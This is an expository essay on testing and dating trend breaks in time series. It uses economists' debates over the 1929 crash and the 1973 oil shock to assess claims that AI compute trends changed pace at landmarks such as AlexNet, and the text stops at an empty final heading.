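# Dating AI trend breaks to landmark events such as AlexNet, AlphaGo and reasoning models

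## Trend breaks, and why it matters when the date is chosen

People who chart the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) often say that a trend changed pace at a famous release. Examples include AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012; AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat professional Go players in 2015 and 2016; and o1, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024 after training it to write out long reasoning before it answers. Usually someone picked the date after looking at the chart, which makes the break look better supported than it is.

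Economists faced the same problem decades earlier, in series such as national output, and developed most of the tools for dealing with it. A *trend break* is a lasting change in the growth rate or level of a series, and the *break date* is the date an analyst assigns to it. A *landmark* is a memorable release or event that people link to a break. A break is *prespecified* if someone chose its date before examining the series, on grounds independent of the series. It is *post hoc* if someone chose the date after examining the series, by eye or with a computer search.

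### Straight lines and kinks

Many quantities in AI, such as the computing power used to train the largest models, grow roughly exponentially, meaning they multiply by about the same factor every year. Such a series appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart, because equal vertical distances represent equal ratios. If the logarithm is to base 2, the slope $b$ is the number of doublings per year, and the *doubling time* is $12/b$ months. For example, a slope of 2 means the quantity doubles every six months.

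The simplest trend break is a change of slope without a jump. The chart then shows a *kinked line*, two straight segments that meet at the break date $T$:

$$y_t = a + b\,t + c\,\max(0,\ t - T) + e_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the logarithm of the quantity at time $t$, and $e_t$ is its deviation from the line. The slope is $b$ before $T$ and $b + c$ after it. A *level shift* is a one-off jump, which adds a term that is 0 up to $T$ and a constant $d$ afterwards. A series can also jump and change slope at the same time. Kim (2010), in *Common Local Breaks in Time Trends for Large Panel Data*, calls the kinked line a "joint broken trend", the pure jump a "mean shift" and the combination a "local disjoint trend".

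Whether a break shifts the level or changes the growth rate matters a good deal for forecasts. Take a quantity that doubles every year. A level shift by a factor of four puts it two years ahead of its old path and keeps it there. If the doubling time instead falls to six months, the quantity is only twice what it would have been after one year, but 32 times after five. With noisy data, the two are hard to tell apart in the first year or so.

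### Testing a date fixed in advance

Suppose an analyst has a date in hand before seeing the series. The standard test comes from a 1960 paper by the economist Gregory Chow, although, as the econometrician Hansen (1992) notes, it is a direct application of the analysis of covariance, which goes back to the 1920s. The null hypothesis is that one line describes the whole series. The analyst fits that line and adds up the squared vertical distances of the points from it, which gives the sum of squared errors, SSE. Then the analyst splits the series at $T$, fits a separate line to each part, and adds up the squared distances again to get SSE(T). Two lines always fit at least as well as one. What matters is whether the improvement exceeds what chance would give, and the F statistic, which Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, sets out for this case, measures that:

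$$F(T) = \frac{(\mathrm{SSE} - \mathrm{SSE}(T))/k}{\mathrm{SSE}(T)/(n - m)}$$

The number of observations is $n$, the number of coefficients that may change at the break is $k$, and the split model has $m$ coefficients in all.

Say there are 40 models on a chart. One line leaves an SSE of 12.0, and two separate lines, split at the date fixed beforehand, leave 10.0. Both the intercept and the slope may change, so $k$ is 2 and $m$ is 4. Then F is (2.0/2) divided by (10.0/36), or 3.6. If there were no break, F would exceed 3.26 only 5% of the time, so the analyst rejects the single line at the 5% level; the p-value is about 3.8%. (For a kinked line only the slope changes, so $k$ would be 1 and $m$ would be 3.)

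Even in this clean case, a significant result at the date of an event may reflect a change at a different date, as Boldea and Hall (2025) warn in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*. If the slope of a series changed in 2015, a Chow test at 2017 will probably also reject the single line, because two lines that break at the wrong date still fit better than one. So the test can support the claim that the series did not follow one line throughout. It gives much weaker support to the claim that the change came in 2017, and almost none to the claim that a particular release in 2017 caused it.

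### When the date comes from a search

If the analyst tries every possible date and reports the one with the largest F, the 5% critical value of 3.26 no longer applies. When there is no break, a single 5% test gives a false alarm one time in twenty, but twenty independent tests would give at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates are far from independent because they share most of their data, so each extra date raises the false alarm rate by less, but the increase is still large.

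The usual tables fail here because the break date has no meaning if no break exists, and standard testing theory does not cover a parameter that exists only under the alternative hypothesis. In 1960, the economist Richard Quandt proposed computing the statistic at every date and looking at the largest. Hansen recounts that few people used the idea because nobody knew how the largest statistic behaves when there is no break. Donald Andrews was among those who supplied that theory around 1990, and he published tables of critical values in 1993. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) corrected and refined them with 100,000 simulated series. Some of the 5% values are below.

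| Dates searched | One coefficient may change | Two coefficients may change |
|---|---|---|
| A single date, fixed in advance | 3.79 | 5.97 |
| Middle 10% of the series | 5.65 | 8.25 |
| Middle 30% | 6.97 | 9.80 |
| Middle 70% | 8.68 | 11.72 |
| Middle 90% | 9.71 | 12.80 |

These numbers are on the scale of the Wald statistic, which is closely related to F and about $k$ times as large, so the F of 3.6 in the example corresponds to 7.2. That exceeds 5.97, the threshold for a date fixed in advance. It is well below 11.72, the threshold for a search over the middle 70% of the series, and below even the 10% threshold for that search, 10.00. The data and the fitted lines are the same in both cases, and only how the analyst chose the date differs.

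Even searching only the middle tenth of the series (the second row of the table) raises the critical value by about 40% as much as searching the middle 70% does.

Searches for a break date normally leave out the first and last 15% of the observations, as Hansen recommends in his 2012 lectures, because a line fitted to a handful of points at one end is too unreliable. As a result, these tests have little power to detect a break near the end of the data, which makes it hard to tell whether the newest models have changed the trend.

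Andrews's table also assumes that the explanatory variables are stationary, meaning that their statistical behaviour stays the same over time. Charts of AI progress violate this assumption because the explanatory variable in a trend line is calendar time, which only increases. The table is therefore only a rough guide to how much searching for a break date raises the threshold for statistical significance. An analyst testing an actual trend should find the threshold by simulation.

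Boldea and Hall give the recipe, a form of *bootstrap*:

1. Fit the model without a break to the whole series.
2. Multiply each residual, meaning each point's distance from the line, by a random number with mean 0 and variance 1.
3. Add the results back to the line. This makes an artificial series that has no break but has similar noise.
4. Search that series for its largest F, exactly as in the real one.
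5. Repeat some 400 or 1,000 times.

The p-value is the share of artificial series whose largest F exceeds the real one. Boldea and Hall recommend always using this bootstrap, even where a valid table exists, because it does better in samples of realistic size. The choice of method can change the conclusion. In Hansen's lectures, a regression for US output growth from 1960 to 2011 gave a largest Wald statistic of 27. The table gave a p-value of 0.008, but a bootstrap gave 0.106, so the break was not significant even at the 10% level.

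Christiano (1988), in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, measured how often a search across dates finds a break where there is none. He fitted an unbroken trend to the logarithm of quarterly US gross national product from 1948 to 1987, then generated 1,000 artificial series from the fit, none of which contained a break. In each series, he computed the F statistic for a break at 154 dates. The textbook 5% critical value was 3.1. The correct value for a date fixed in advance, in the middle of the sample, was 5.5, because the textbook distribution is inaccurate for a series this short and this strongly correlated from quarter to quarter. The correct value for the largest F across all the dates was 10.2. A researcher who searched all the dates and applied the textbook value would have wrongly found a break in 98% of the artificial series.

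In the real data, the largest F was 6.14, in early 1950. Its textbook p-value is 0.3%, which most readers would consider overwhelming evidence of a break. Once Christiano allowed for the search over dates, the p-value rose to a little over 40%. The result was even less unusual under his second null model, in which shocks to output never fade.

### Choosing by eye is a search too

An analyst who sees a bend in the chart, remembers what came out that year and tests only that date has still searched for a break. Like a computer search, the analyst has passed over the dates where the points lie along a single line and stopped where they seem to bend. Hansen explains in a 1992 article that if the analyst plots the data to find a candidate date, the Chow statistic no longer has its ordinary distribution, and the analyst may have picked a date that suggests a break when none occurred.

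Christiano adds that researchers also pick dates by looking at related series, or at the suggestion of colleagues who have done so. Someone who has read ten blog posts about a bend in a chart cannot test for that bend as if the date had been chosen independently of the data, even if they have never opened the data themselves. This seems to me the hardest part of the problem, because an informal search leaves no record of how many dates were considered.

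Christiano repeated his simulations for researchers who consider only dates within one decade or within six years. The 5% critical value fell from 10.2 for a full search to 8.2 for one decade and 7.3 for six years, still well above the 5.5 for a date fixed in advance. A researcher who used critical values suited to a fixed date would have found a false break in 72% of the series that had none after a full search, in 28% after searching one decade and in 20% after searching six years. A researcher who looks for a break somewhere around a well-known event is roughly in the six-year case.

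The alternative is to take the date from an event. Pierre Perron did this for US output with the 1929 crash and the 1973 oil shock. Hansen accepts such dates only if the researcher can argue that the choice of event did not depend on the series. There are many events to choose from, and people tend to remember the ones that a change in the series seemed to follow. Christiano's stricter proposal is that researchers should state the rule they would have used to pick a date from all the observations, and then simulate that rule. Anyone who favours one date would then have to explain why a break is more likely there than at the other possible dates.

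### How well can the data place a break?

Many analysts estimate the break date from the data instead of fixing it in advance. They usually use least squares, fitting the broken line at every admissible date and keeping the date with the smallest sum of squared errors (SSE). Hansen advises plotting SSE against the candidate dates. A sharp V in the plot suggests a well-defined break, while a shallow basin suggests a weak break or none.

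To decide whether the broken line is worth having at all, analysts often use the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters:

$$\mathrm{BIC} = n \ln(\mathrm{SSE}/n) + p \ln n$$

Here $p$ is the number of parameters, and a lower BIC is better. In the example with 40 models, the single line has two parameters and a BIC of −40.8. The two separate lines have four parameters and a BIC of −40.7, which is almost the same. But if the date was chosen from the data, it counts as a fifth parameter, and the BIC rises to −37.0, clearly worse than the single line. An analyst who searches for the date and forgets to count it gives the break an advantage of 3.7 points. Even counting it may not be enough, because BIC applies the same penalty to a date as to any other parameter, while searching over many dates can improve the fit more than adding one ordinary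 coefficient.

Analysts often estimate the uncertainty of the date itself with a *bootstrap interval*. They resample the data many times, refit the broken line each time, and report the range that holds, say, the middle 95% of the estimated dates. Unlike the bootstrap above, which used artificial series without a break to see how large F gets by luck, this one includes a break in every refit because the model requires one. The interval therefore describes where a break would lie if there is one.

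Least squares can find a break in a regression where none exists and give it a plausible-looking confidence interval. In one of Hansen's artificial series, the average never changed and only the noise increased, at observation 70. Least squares still placed a break in the regression at observation 84, with a confidence interval from 78 to 90. A bootstrap test on the same series gave a p-value of 0.11, which is too weak as evidence of a break to justify dating one.

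Where a break does exist, the data often fix the slopes much better than the date. Bai (1997), in *Estimation Of A Change Point In Multiple Regression Models*, derived the distribution of the least-squares date, and the case of a level shift shows the logic most simply. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the series jumps by $d$, the 95% interval is about

$$\hat{T} \pm 11\,\sigma^2/d^2$$

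observations. A jump as large as the noise gives an interval of 11 observations either way; a jump twice as large gives about three. The length of the series does not appear in the formula. Only the points near the jump help to place it, and further years of data at either end add nothing. They do sharpen the two averages. With 50 observations on each side, each average has a standard error of 0.14$\sigma$, and with 200 it has half that. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, state the general result: the estimated date does not converge on the true date as the series lengthens, yet the other coefficients behave as if the analyst had known the date all along.

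The date is easier to estimate when the trend is a kinked line, because points far from the kink also carry some information about where the segments meet. It is still harder to estimate than the slopes. For evenly spaced observations with independent noise and a kink in the middle, the standard error of the date is about $4\sigma/(c\sqrt{n})$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $c$ is the change in slope and $n$ is the number of observations. Suppose 64 models are spread over ten years and scattered around the line with a standard deviation of one doubling, and the doubling time falls from 12 months to 6 at the halfway point. The 95% interval for the earlier doubling time runs from about 10 to 16 months, and for the later one from 5.4 to 6.8, so growth clearly sped up. But the 95% interval for the date is a year either way. Ten more years of data at the same density would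 cut the error in the slopes by almost two thirds, but the error in the date by less than a third.

Real intervals may need to be wider still. According to Casini and Perron, intervals from Bai's method contain the true date less often than they should when the break is small. The method's approximation assumes that the break shrinks slowly as the sample grows, and it also works poorly for a change in a linear trend, which is the case that matters for AI charts. A method by Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller covers the true date more reliably, but its intervals can stretch across the whole sample. Hansen computed both 90% intervals for a fall in the volatility of US growth, which his tests strongly supported. Bai's method placed the break between the second and fourth quarters of 1983, while the Elliott–Müller interval ran from late 1980 to late 1993.

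### How often a landmark turns up by chance

An interval of a year or two leaves room for many landmarks, and this is where a match with a famous release loses most of its force. Suppose that landmarks fall at random, three a year on average, with no connection to the series at all. Pick any date. The stretch from three months before it to three months after lasts half a year, so it contains 1.5 landmarks on average. The chance that it contains none is exp(−1.5), or 22%. The chance of at least one is

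$$1 - e^{-1.5} \approx 0.78$$

With three landmarks a year, nearly four out of five arbitrary dates fall within three months of one, and 95% fall within six months. With one landmark a year, 39% fall within three months, but a list that includes notable models, papers, chips and contests will easily reach three a year.

A match between a landmark and a trend break is weak evidence that the landmark caused the break. Suppose someone initially puts the probability of that at 50%. If a real cause would always produce a match, and coincidence produces one 78% of the time, then a match multiplies the odds by 1/0.78, or about 1.3, which raises the probability to 56%. Even this overstates the evidence, because the calculation treats a landmark's fame as independent of the chart, and some releases became famous because they stood out on it.

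The result is very different if the analyst names a single landmark before seeing the series. Over a twelve-year series, an unrelated break would fall within three months of that landmark only about 4% of the time. A match therefore multiplies the odds that the break is related to the landmark by 24, raising a 50% probability to 96%. This is the best case, in which the break's date is estimated precisely and the landmark's effect is immediate. Kim allows the delay between a common cause and the resulting change of trend to vary from series to series. Many explanations of AI trends also need a delay, because laboratories take time to adopt a new method. If a break at any time in the two years after the landmark counts as a match, an unrelated break would match 17% of the time. A match then multiplies the odds by 6, raising a 50% probability to 86%, provided that the analyst also chose the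 two-year window before seeing the series.

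## The 1929 crash and the 1973 oil shock: dates taken from history

Economists' longest argument over break dates taken from history began in 1989. The stated question was whether shocks to US output are permanent, but the answer turned out to depend on the breaks at the Wall Street crash of October 1929 and the oil shock of October 1973, when Arab producers cut exports and the price of crude roughly quadrupled within months.

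### Do shocks to output fade?

Let $y_t$ be the logarithm of output in year $t$, and $u_t$ its distance from a straight trend line:

$$y_t = a + b\,t + u_t, \qquad u_t = \rho\,u_{t-1} + e_t$$

Here $e_t$ is the new shock in year $t$, and $\rho$ is the share of last year's deviation that carries over into this year. Suppose a recession pushes output 5% below the trend. If $\rho$ is 0.8, output is 1.6% below the trend five years later and 0.5% below it after ten. If $\rho$ is exactly 1, the whole 5% carries over every year and output never returns to its old path. Economists call this case a *unit root*, because $\rho$ is a root of the equation that describes the series and equals one. If $\rho$ is below 1, the series is *trend-stationary*.

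Christiano and Eichenbaum, in *Unit Roots in Real GNP*, reduce the difference to how much a surprise in output today should change the best forecast for the infinitely distant future. If the answer is zero, output is trend-stationary. The answer also matters for policy. If recessions are temporary departures from a trend, a government has good reason to spend or cut interest rates until output recovers. If most shocks are permanent, the trend itself has moved, and the government has less of a gap to close.

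In 1982, Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser tested 14 annual US series for a unit root, including output, employment, prices, wages and the money stock. The series started between 1860 and 1909 and ended in 1970. Nelson and Plosser used the standard Dickey-Fuller test, which estimates $\rho$ and computes a t statistic for the hypothesis that $\rho$ equals 1. A more negative statistic is stronger evidence against a unit root. They could not reject a unit root in any series except the unemployment rate. Many economists took this as evidence that shocks to the economy are largely permanent.

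### How a break can look like a unit root

Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, argued that the unbroken trend line had distorted the test's result. If shocks fade quickly but the trend dropped once, in 1929, a single line through the whole series lies below output for years before the crash and above it for years afterwards. Deviations that last for decades look like shocks that never fade, so the estimate of $\rho$ comes out close to 1. Perron showed that if a series fluctuates around a broken trend, the standard tests cannot reject a unit root, even with unlimited data.

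Perron put a break into the trend at a known date and then tested for a unit root. For the Nelson–Plosser data, which end before the oil shock, he used 1929. He let the level drop after the crash and, for real wages and stock prices, let the slope change as well. For postwar quarterly GNP, he let the slope change after 1973. He allowed a one-time change under both the unit-root hypothesis and the trend-stationary alternative, so a break in the trend could not by itself explain a rejection of the unit root.

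Perron left out the unemployment rate and added quarterly GNP, which kept the total at 14 series. With an unbroken trend, the standard test had not rejected a unit root in any of them. With the breaks included, he rejected it at the 5% level in 11, all except consumer prices, the velocity of money and the interest rate. He concluded that only the 1929 crash and the 1973 oil shock had lasting effects.

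### The case for taking the dates as given

Perron treated both events as *exogenous*, meaning that they came from outside the process that generates the economy's ordinary ups and downs. Similarly, when statisticians know that a strike or a new law disturbed a series, they model the event explicitly instead of treating its effect as noise.

There are good reasons to take these dates from history. US output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933. A model in which ordinary annual shocks are a few percent would almost never produce that, so treating the Depression as another draw from the same distribution distorts the estimates for every other year. The oil embargo followed a war between Israel and its neighbours, and nothing in the past behaviour of US GNP could have predicted it. A historian who had never seen the 14 series would probably put both events on a short list of economic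 turning points. Perron also used 1929 for all the Nelson–Plosser data, whereas a researcher looking for rejections could have picked a different year for each series.

Researchers who search for a break date that is already known will also miss real effects more often, because searching raises the threshold for significance.

The weak point is the word "exogenous," which has two meanings here. The oil embargo had causes outside the US economy, but that does not show that Perron chose 1973 without regard to what US output did next. Hansen made this objection in 1992, using the oil shock as his example. Economists "know" that the shock is associated with a slowdown because a slowdown followed it, so in his view a conventional test cannot establish whether the shock affected GNP.

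The events left off the list support this. The panic of 1907, two world wars, the end of the Bretton Woods system of exchange rates in 1971 and the second oil shock of 1979 were all large and well documented, and at least some of them were as external to the US economy as the embargo. If GNP growth had slowed in 1979 instead, the second oil shock would have been just as natural a choice. The 1929 crash was also never wholly outside the economy, because share prices depend partly on expected profits. The bank failures of the next four years may have done more lasting damage than the crash itself.

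Hansen also tested the growth of annual US output per head from 1889 to 1987 for any lasting drift in the coefficients, using a test that needs no break date. The statistics were 0.03 for the intercept and 0.19 for the persistence of growth, both well below the 5% critical value of 0.47, so he found no sign that average growth had changed. This is only weak evidence against a slowdown in 1973, because just 14 of the 99 years come after it. It is even weaker evidence about 1929, because a one-off drop in the level of output lowers growth for only a few years.

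### Re-running the tests with a search

In 1992, one issue of the *Journal of Business & Economic Statistics* carried several papers that treated the break date as unknown. One was the published version of Christiano's study of searches for a break in GNP. Christiano had reason to look for a break, because missing one would bias estimates of the long-run effect of income shocks upwards, but he found the evidence too weak to abandon an unbroken trend.

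*Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil-Price Shock* (Zivot and Andrews, 1992), published in the same issue, uses Perron's test and data but searches for the break date. It computes a version of his statistic at every admissible date and keeps the most negative one, which comes from the date least favourable to a unit root. It then derives the distribution of that minimum when there is a unit root and no break. The 5% critical values for large samples show how much searching for the date matters (the middle row assumes a break halfway through the series).

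| Trend allowed in the test | Drop in level | Change in slope |
|---|---|---|
| No break | −3.41 | −3.41 |
| Break at a date fixed in advance | −3.76 | −3.96 |
| Break at a date found by search | −4.80 | −4.42 |

For a series with a drop in level, a statistic of −4.3 therefore comfortably rejects the null hypothesis if the 1929 date was fixed beforehand, but does not reject it if the date was found by a search.

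Six of Perron's 11 rejections of a unit root held at the 5% level: real GNP, nominal GNP, industrial production, employment, nominal wages and stock prices. The rejections for real GNP per head, the GNP price index, the money stock, real wages and postwar quarterly GNP did not hold. There was again no rejection for the three series where Perron had found none. Zivot and Andrews considered the case against a unit root stronger than before for real GNP, nominal GNP and industrial production, because it no longer depended on anyone's choice of date. The search picked 1929 in most of the series with a drop in level.

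When the break date was not supplied in advance, several series still supported the 1929 break. The evidence for the 1973 break came only from quarterly GNP, and the rejection for that series disappeared.

The middle row of critical values would be right if Perron had picked his dates without any knowledge of the series, and the bottom row if he had tried every date in every series. He did neither, so the correct threshold lies between the two, and nobody can calculate it without knowing which other events he would have accepted. Of the 14 verdicts, six rejections and three failures to reject are the same at either threshold. The other five depend on how much informal searching one thinks Perron did before choosing 1929 and 1973.

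Banerjee, Lumsdaine and Stock (1992) reached a similar result for quarterly GNP with different methods in *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit Root and Trend Break Hypotheses*. They also treated the break date as unknown, and studied postwar output in seven rich countries. They could not reject a unit root in five of them, including the United States, though Japanese output looked stationary around a shifted trend.

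Econometricians later showed that Zivot and Andrews's test is also flawed. Their test allows for a break only if the series has no unit root, whereas Perron's allowed for one either way. If a series has both a unit root and a large break, Zivot and Andrews's test can wrongly reject the unit root because of the break. Some of the six surviving rejections are therefore less secure than they look. The agreement on 1929 is also less convincing, because the date that gives the most negative statistic is not a reliable estimate of when the trend broke.

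### Perron's reply

Perron (1997), in *Further Evidence on Breaking Trend Functions in Macroeconomic Variables*, treated the date of the change as unknown instead of fixing it in advance. He tried several ways of choosing the date from the data and calculated critical values for each, for both large samples and samples of realistic length. Most of his 1989 rejections still held.

Perron and his critics could reach different counts from much the same data because the test involves choices besides the date. One is how many lagged terms to include in the regression to absorb short-run correlation. Perron discussed this choice at length because the rule for choosing the number of lags also changes the critical values.

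An economist must also choose how much history to use in the search. One who is unwilling to name 1929 may still assume that any break was a fall, since both stories concern a crash or a slowdown. Perron considered searches restricted in this way. Because they ignore upward breaks, they have fewer ways to find a false break and need a less extreme threshold. However, the assumption about direction could itself come from looking at the chart.

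### Searching for the 1973 productivity slowdown

Studies of labour productivity, or output per hour worked, also used the 1973 date. Economists commonly say that US productivity growth slowed in that year. The oil shock was famous at once, but economists did not notice the productivity slowdown for many years, and only much later dated it to about 1973. In the meantime, on the usual account, policymakers overestimated what the economy could produce and kept interest rates too low.

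Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, illustrated the search methods with monthly data on productivity in durable-goods manufacturing from 1947 to 2001. He found strong evidence of a break sometime between 1992 and 1996 and weaker evidence of breaks in the 1960s and early 1980s, but did not find one at the customary date of 1973.

*US Labor Productivity*, part of the documentation for the statistics package strucchange, includes a worked example that applies least squares to the same data. It explains each month's growth by the previous month's and finds the best break dates for any given number of breaks.

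| Breaks allowed | Best dates | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −4,221 |
| 1 | December 1981 | −4,220 |
| 2 | July 1965, April 1991 | −4,213 |
| 3 | August 1956, November 1965, April 1991 | −4,207 |
| 4 | August 1956, July 1965, December 1981, May 1991 | −4,194 |
| 5 | the same four and September 1973 | −4,176 |

The model with no break has the best BIC, but only by one point. A test for a single break, however, rejects the no-break model. The Wald statistic for December 1981, calculated from the sums of squared errors, is about 18, well above the critical value of 11.72 in Andrews's table for a search over the middle 70% of a series. The growth process therefore probably changed at some point, but the estimated date depends on how many breaks the model allows. December 1981 is the best date for a single break, is not selected with two or three breaks, and is selected again with four.

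September 1973 appears only in the last row. Adding it to the other four dates reduces the sum of squared errors by 0.3%, which gives a Wald statistic of about 1.7. The statistic would have to be about 6 for the break to be significant, even if the analyst had fixed the date in advance. Someone who wanted to find a break at the oil shock could still report the five-break model and point to a date one month before the embargo.

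*Has the Productivity Trend Steepened in the 1990s?*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, reports statistically significant breaks in productivity growth for the whole nonfarm business sector in late 1972, early 1982 and late 1990, with a sharp slowdown after the first. The durable-goods manufacturing result does not rule out a slowdown in the early 1970s, because it covers only one sector and relies on monthly growth rates, which are very noisy.

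The estimated date of a break depends on the method as well as the series. *Estimation of a Structural Break Point in Linear Regression Models* (2018) fits a model with one break to postwar US output growth up to 2018. Ordinary least squares puts the break about three quarters of the way through the sample, around 2000. A modified estimator, designed to avoid the tendency of least squares to place small breaks near the ends of a sample, puts it in the first quarter of 1973, and gives the same date on a shorter sample. The paper also notes that an earlier study by Jushan Bai, Robin Lumsdaine and James Stock rejected an unbroken US trend in most of its tests, but that its confidence interval for the break date excluded the 1970s slowdown.

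When searches find a break in the early 1970s, it tends to come slightly too early for the oil shock to have caused it. The embargo began in October 1973, after both the late-1972 date for nonfarm business and the early-1973 date for output. In productivity data from 15 countries, a search placed breaks for six of them, including Canada, France and Japan, between the third quarter of 1969 and the end of 1972. The dates are too uncertain to rule out the oil shock, since an error of a year or so would be enough to reverse the order in the US data. But they fit equally well with a slowdown that began before the embargo and was later linked to it.

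### Which questions the tests left open

By the late 1990s, economists had largely accepted that the threshold must reflect how the researcher chose the date. Perron had moved to unknown dates, and the survey by Casini and Perron treats break dates as unknown in its basic model. The 1929 break held up reasonably well under this change, but the 1973 break in GNP did not, at least as evidence against a unit root.

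Economists did not agree on what a known event implies about the trend. Perron's approach assumes that the crash and the oil shock had permanent effects. Ohanian and Kilian (1998), in *Is There a Trend Break in U.S. GNP?*, object that standard economic theory predicts large but temporary effects from events such as wars and depressions. The usual tests do not allow for a long, slow recovery, which can then be mistaken for a lasting change in the trend. They conclude that economists should use these tests only where an apparent break has no plausible economic explanation. This reverses the argument for historical dates, because a good account of the Depression may explain why output stayed low for a decade without implying that its trend had shifted.

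The unit-root model and Perron's account both include shocks that permanently change the trend, but they differ on how often these occur. In the unit-root model, one arrives every period. In Perron's account, only two arrived in about a century, and all the others were noise that faded. Christiano and Eichenbaum answered the question in their subtitle, "Do We Know and Do We Care?", with "No, and maybe not." They thought it very unlikely that postwar data could ever make a compelling case for either side.

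The choice affects forecasts. An economist who treats 1929 and 1973 as exceptional and projects the latest trend line forward gets a narrow range for output decades ahead, because ordinary shocks fade. That range is right only if no third such event occurs, and two past events are very little evidence of how likely one is.

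## AlexNet: did the deep learning trend start in 2010 or 2012?

People who date AI trend breaks to landmark events most often choose 2012, the year of AlexNet. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto built AlexNet for the annual ImageNet contest, in which teams wrote programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A program made an error if the right category was not among its five best guesses. The winner's error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012, AlexNet's was 16.4% and the runner-up's was 26.2%, according to the organisers' paper, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014).

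AlexNet is a deep neural network. It passes an image through many layers of simple units and learns by adjusting its 60 million weights, the strengths of the connections between units. The Toronto team trained it in five to six days on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that were designed for video games and carry out many simple calculations at once.

*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) recounts that no team entered a deep learning model in the contest in 2010 or 2011, and that AlexNet was the only one in 2012. In 2013 there were 24 teams, more than in the previous three years combined, and most used the same type of network as AlexNet. One survey is titled *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018), and *Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026) still credits AlexNet with making GPUs essential to the field.

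AlexNet became famous for its low error rate, but the trend break that people attach to it is usually in *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A sudden improvement in accuracy in 2012 does not show that compute began to grow faster that year.

### A chart that began with AlexNet

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) made the compute trend widely known. It reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. That pace did not last. The chart covered about 15 systems, from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo. OpenAI chose results that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate that compute.

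OpenAI also divided the history into four eras, which it said were roughly visible in the graph. It measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations per second, and training AlexNet took about 0.006 petaflop/s-days.

| Era | Hardware | Typical compute (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2012 | Few researchers used GPUs | none given |
| 2012 to 2014 | 1 to 8 GPUs | 0.001 to 0.1 |
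| 2014 to 2016 | 10 to 100 GPUs | 0.1 to 10 |
| 2016 to 2017 | Specialised chips, and methods that use many more chips at once | none given |

This chart had no data from before 2012, so nobody could have used it to find a break that year. Its only comparison was with Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

In 2019 OpenAI added about ten older results, going back to 1959. They showed a doubling time of about two years up to 2012, and OpenAI now described two eras, with the faster one starting in about 2012. But 2012 is also where the two samples meet, because OpenAI had started its original sample at AlexNet. It aimed to get the estimates in that sample right to within a factor of two or three, and the older ones only to within a factor of ten. The date therefore came from the way OpenAI assembled the data, although the fall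 in doubling time from 24 months to 3.4 months is too large for this to cast doubt on the speed-up. OpenAI cautioned that it was hard to draw a strong conclusion from the data alone.

### The case for 2010

Three years later, in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated the training compute of a larger set of 123 "milestone" systems published since 1952. Compute doubled about every 21 months before the deep learning era and every 6 months during it. They also described a separate trend of very large models from late 2015. They saw no noticeable jump at the transition to deep learning and wrote that it was not clear when the new era began. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary of the paper, puts the start "somewhere between 2010 and 2012". Sevilla, Heim and colleagues used 2010 for their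 main results and defended that choice in an appendix, where they looked in earlier work for each feature people associate with AlexNet.

Sevilla and colleagues cite models at least as large as AlexNet from the early 2000s onwards. One of them, a 2001 face detector, was a cascade of simple classifiers rather than a neural network, but another, a neural network that Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng trained in 2009, had 100 million weights. For depth, Sevilla and colleagues cite *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010), which describes networks with up to nine hidden layers, compared with AlexNet's eight. However, the nine-layer network had only about 9 million weights and did worse than a network with five hidden layers. Researchers had therefore built networks as large as AlexNet and networks as deep as AlexNet by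 2010, but none of these examples was both.

The argument about GPUs is stronger. Researchers trained small neural networks on GPUs in 2005, convolutional networks (AlexNet's type) in 2006, and support vector machines, a rival method, in 2008. Raina's team used GPUs for their large network in 2009. According to Cireşan and colleagues, the gains in 2005 and 2006 were "relatively modest", and until 2007 programmers had to write any calculation as a graphics task. That year NVIDIA released CUDA, a general programming language for its GPUs. By 2010 Cireşan and colleagues were training networks 40 times faster on a GPU than on an ordinary processor (CPU). Their best network took 115 hours to train, which would have been about six months on a CPU at that ratio.

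Earlier networks had also beaten their rivals on benchmarks. The network by Cireşan's group misread 35 of the 10,000 handwritten digits in the MNIST test, against a previous record of 39. In 2010 Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues beat all competitors on a language task based on the *Wall Street Journal*, and in 2011 another network by Cireşan's group won a contest in recognising traffic signs. Sevilla and colleagues conclude that large improvements were not rare before AlexNet. The MNIST result is a poor example, because errors fell by only a tenth, whereas AlexNet made over a third fewer errors than its nearest rival. The traffic sign contest is a better example, because a deep network beat every competitor that used traditional methods, as AlexNet later did at ImageNet.

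The last piece of evidence comes from speech recognition. At a workshop in 2009, Li Deng, Dong Yu and Hinton argued that progress in the field would need deep networks. A 2012 paper presented the shared view of four leading speech laboratories that deep learning would bring major advances. Sevilla and colleagues infer that this view became dominant between 2009 and early 2012, before AlexNet won. This is good evidence that AlexNet did not start the deep learning trend, but it is equally consistent with a start in 2010 or 2011.

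Almost none of this evidence comes from the compute series, which counts in its favour. But 2010 is still not a prespecified break, because Sevilla and colleagues had seen the chart when they described its change of slope as "circa 2010".

### One cause, two dates

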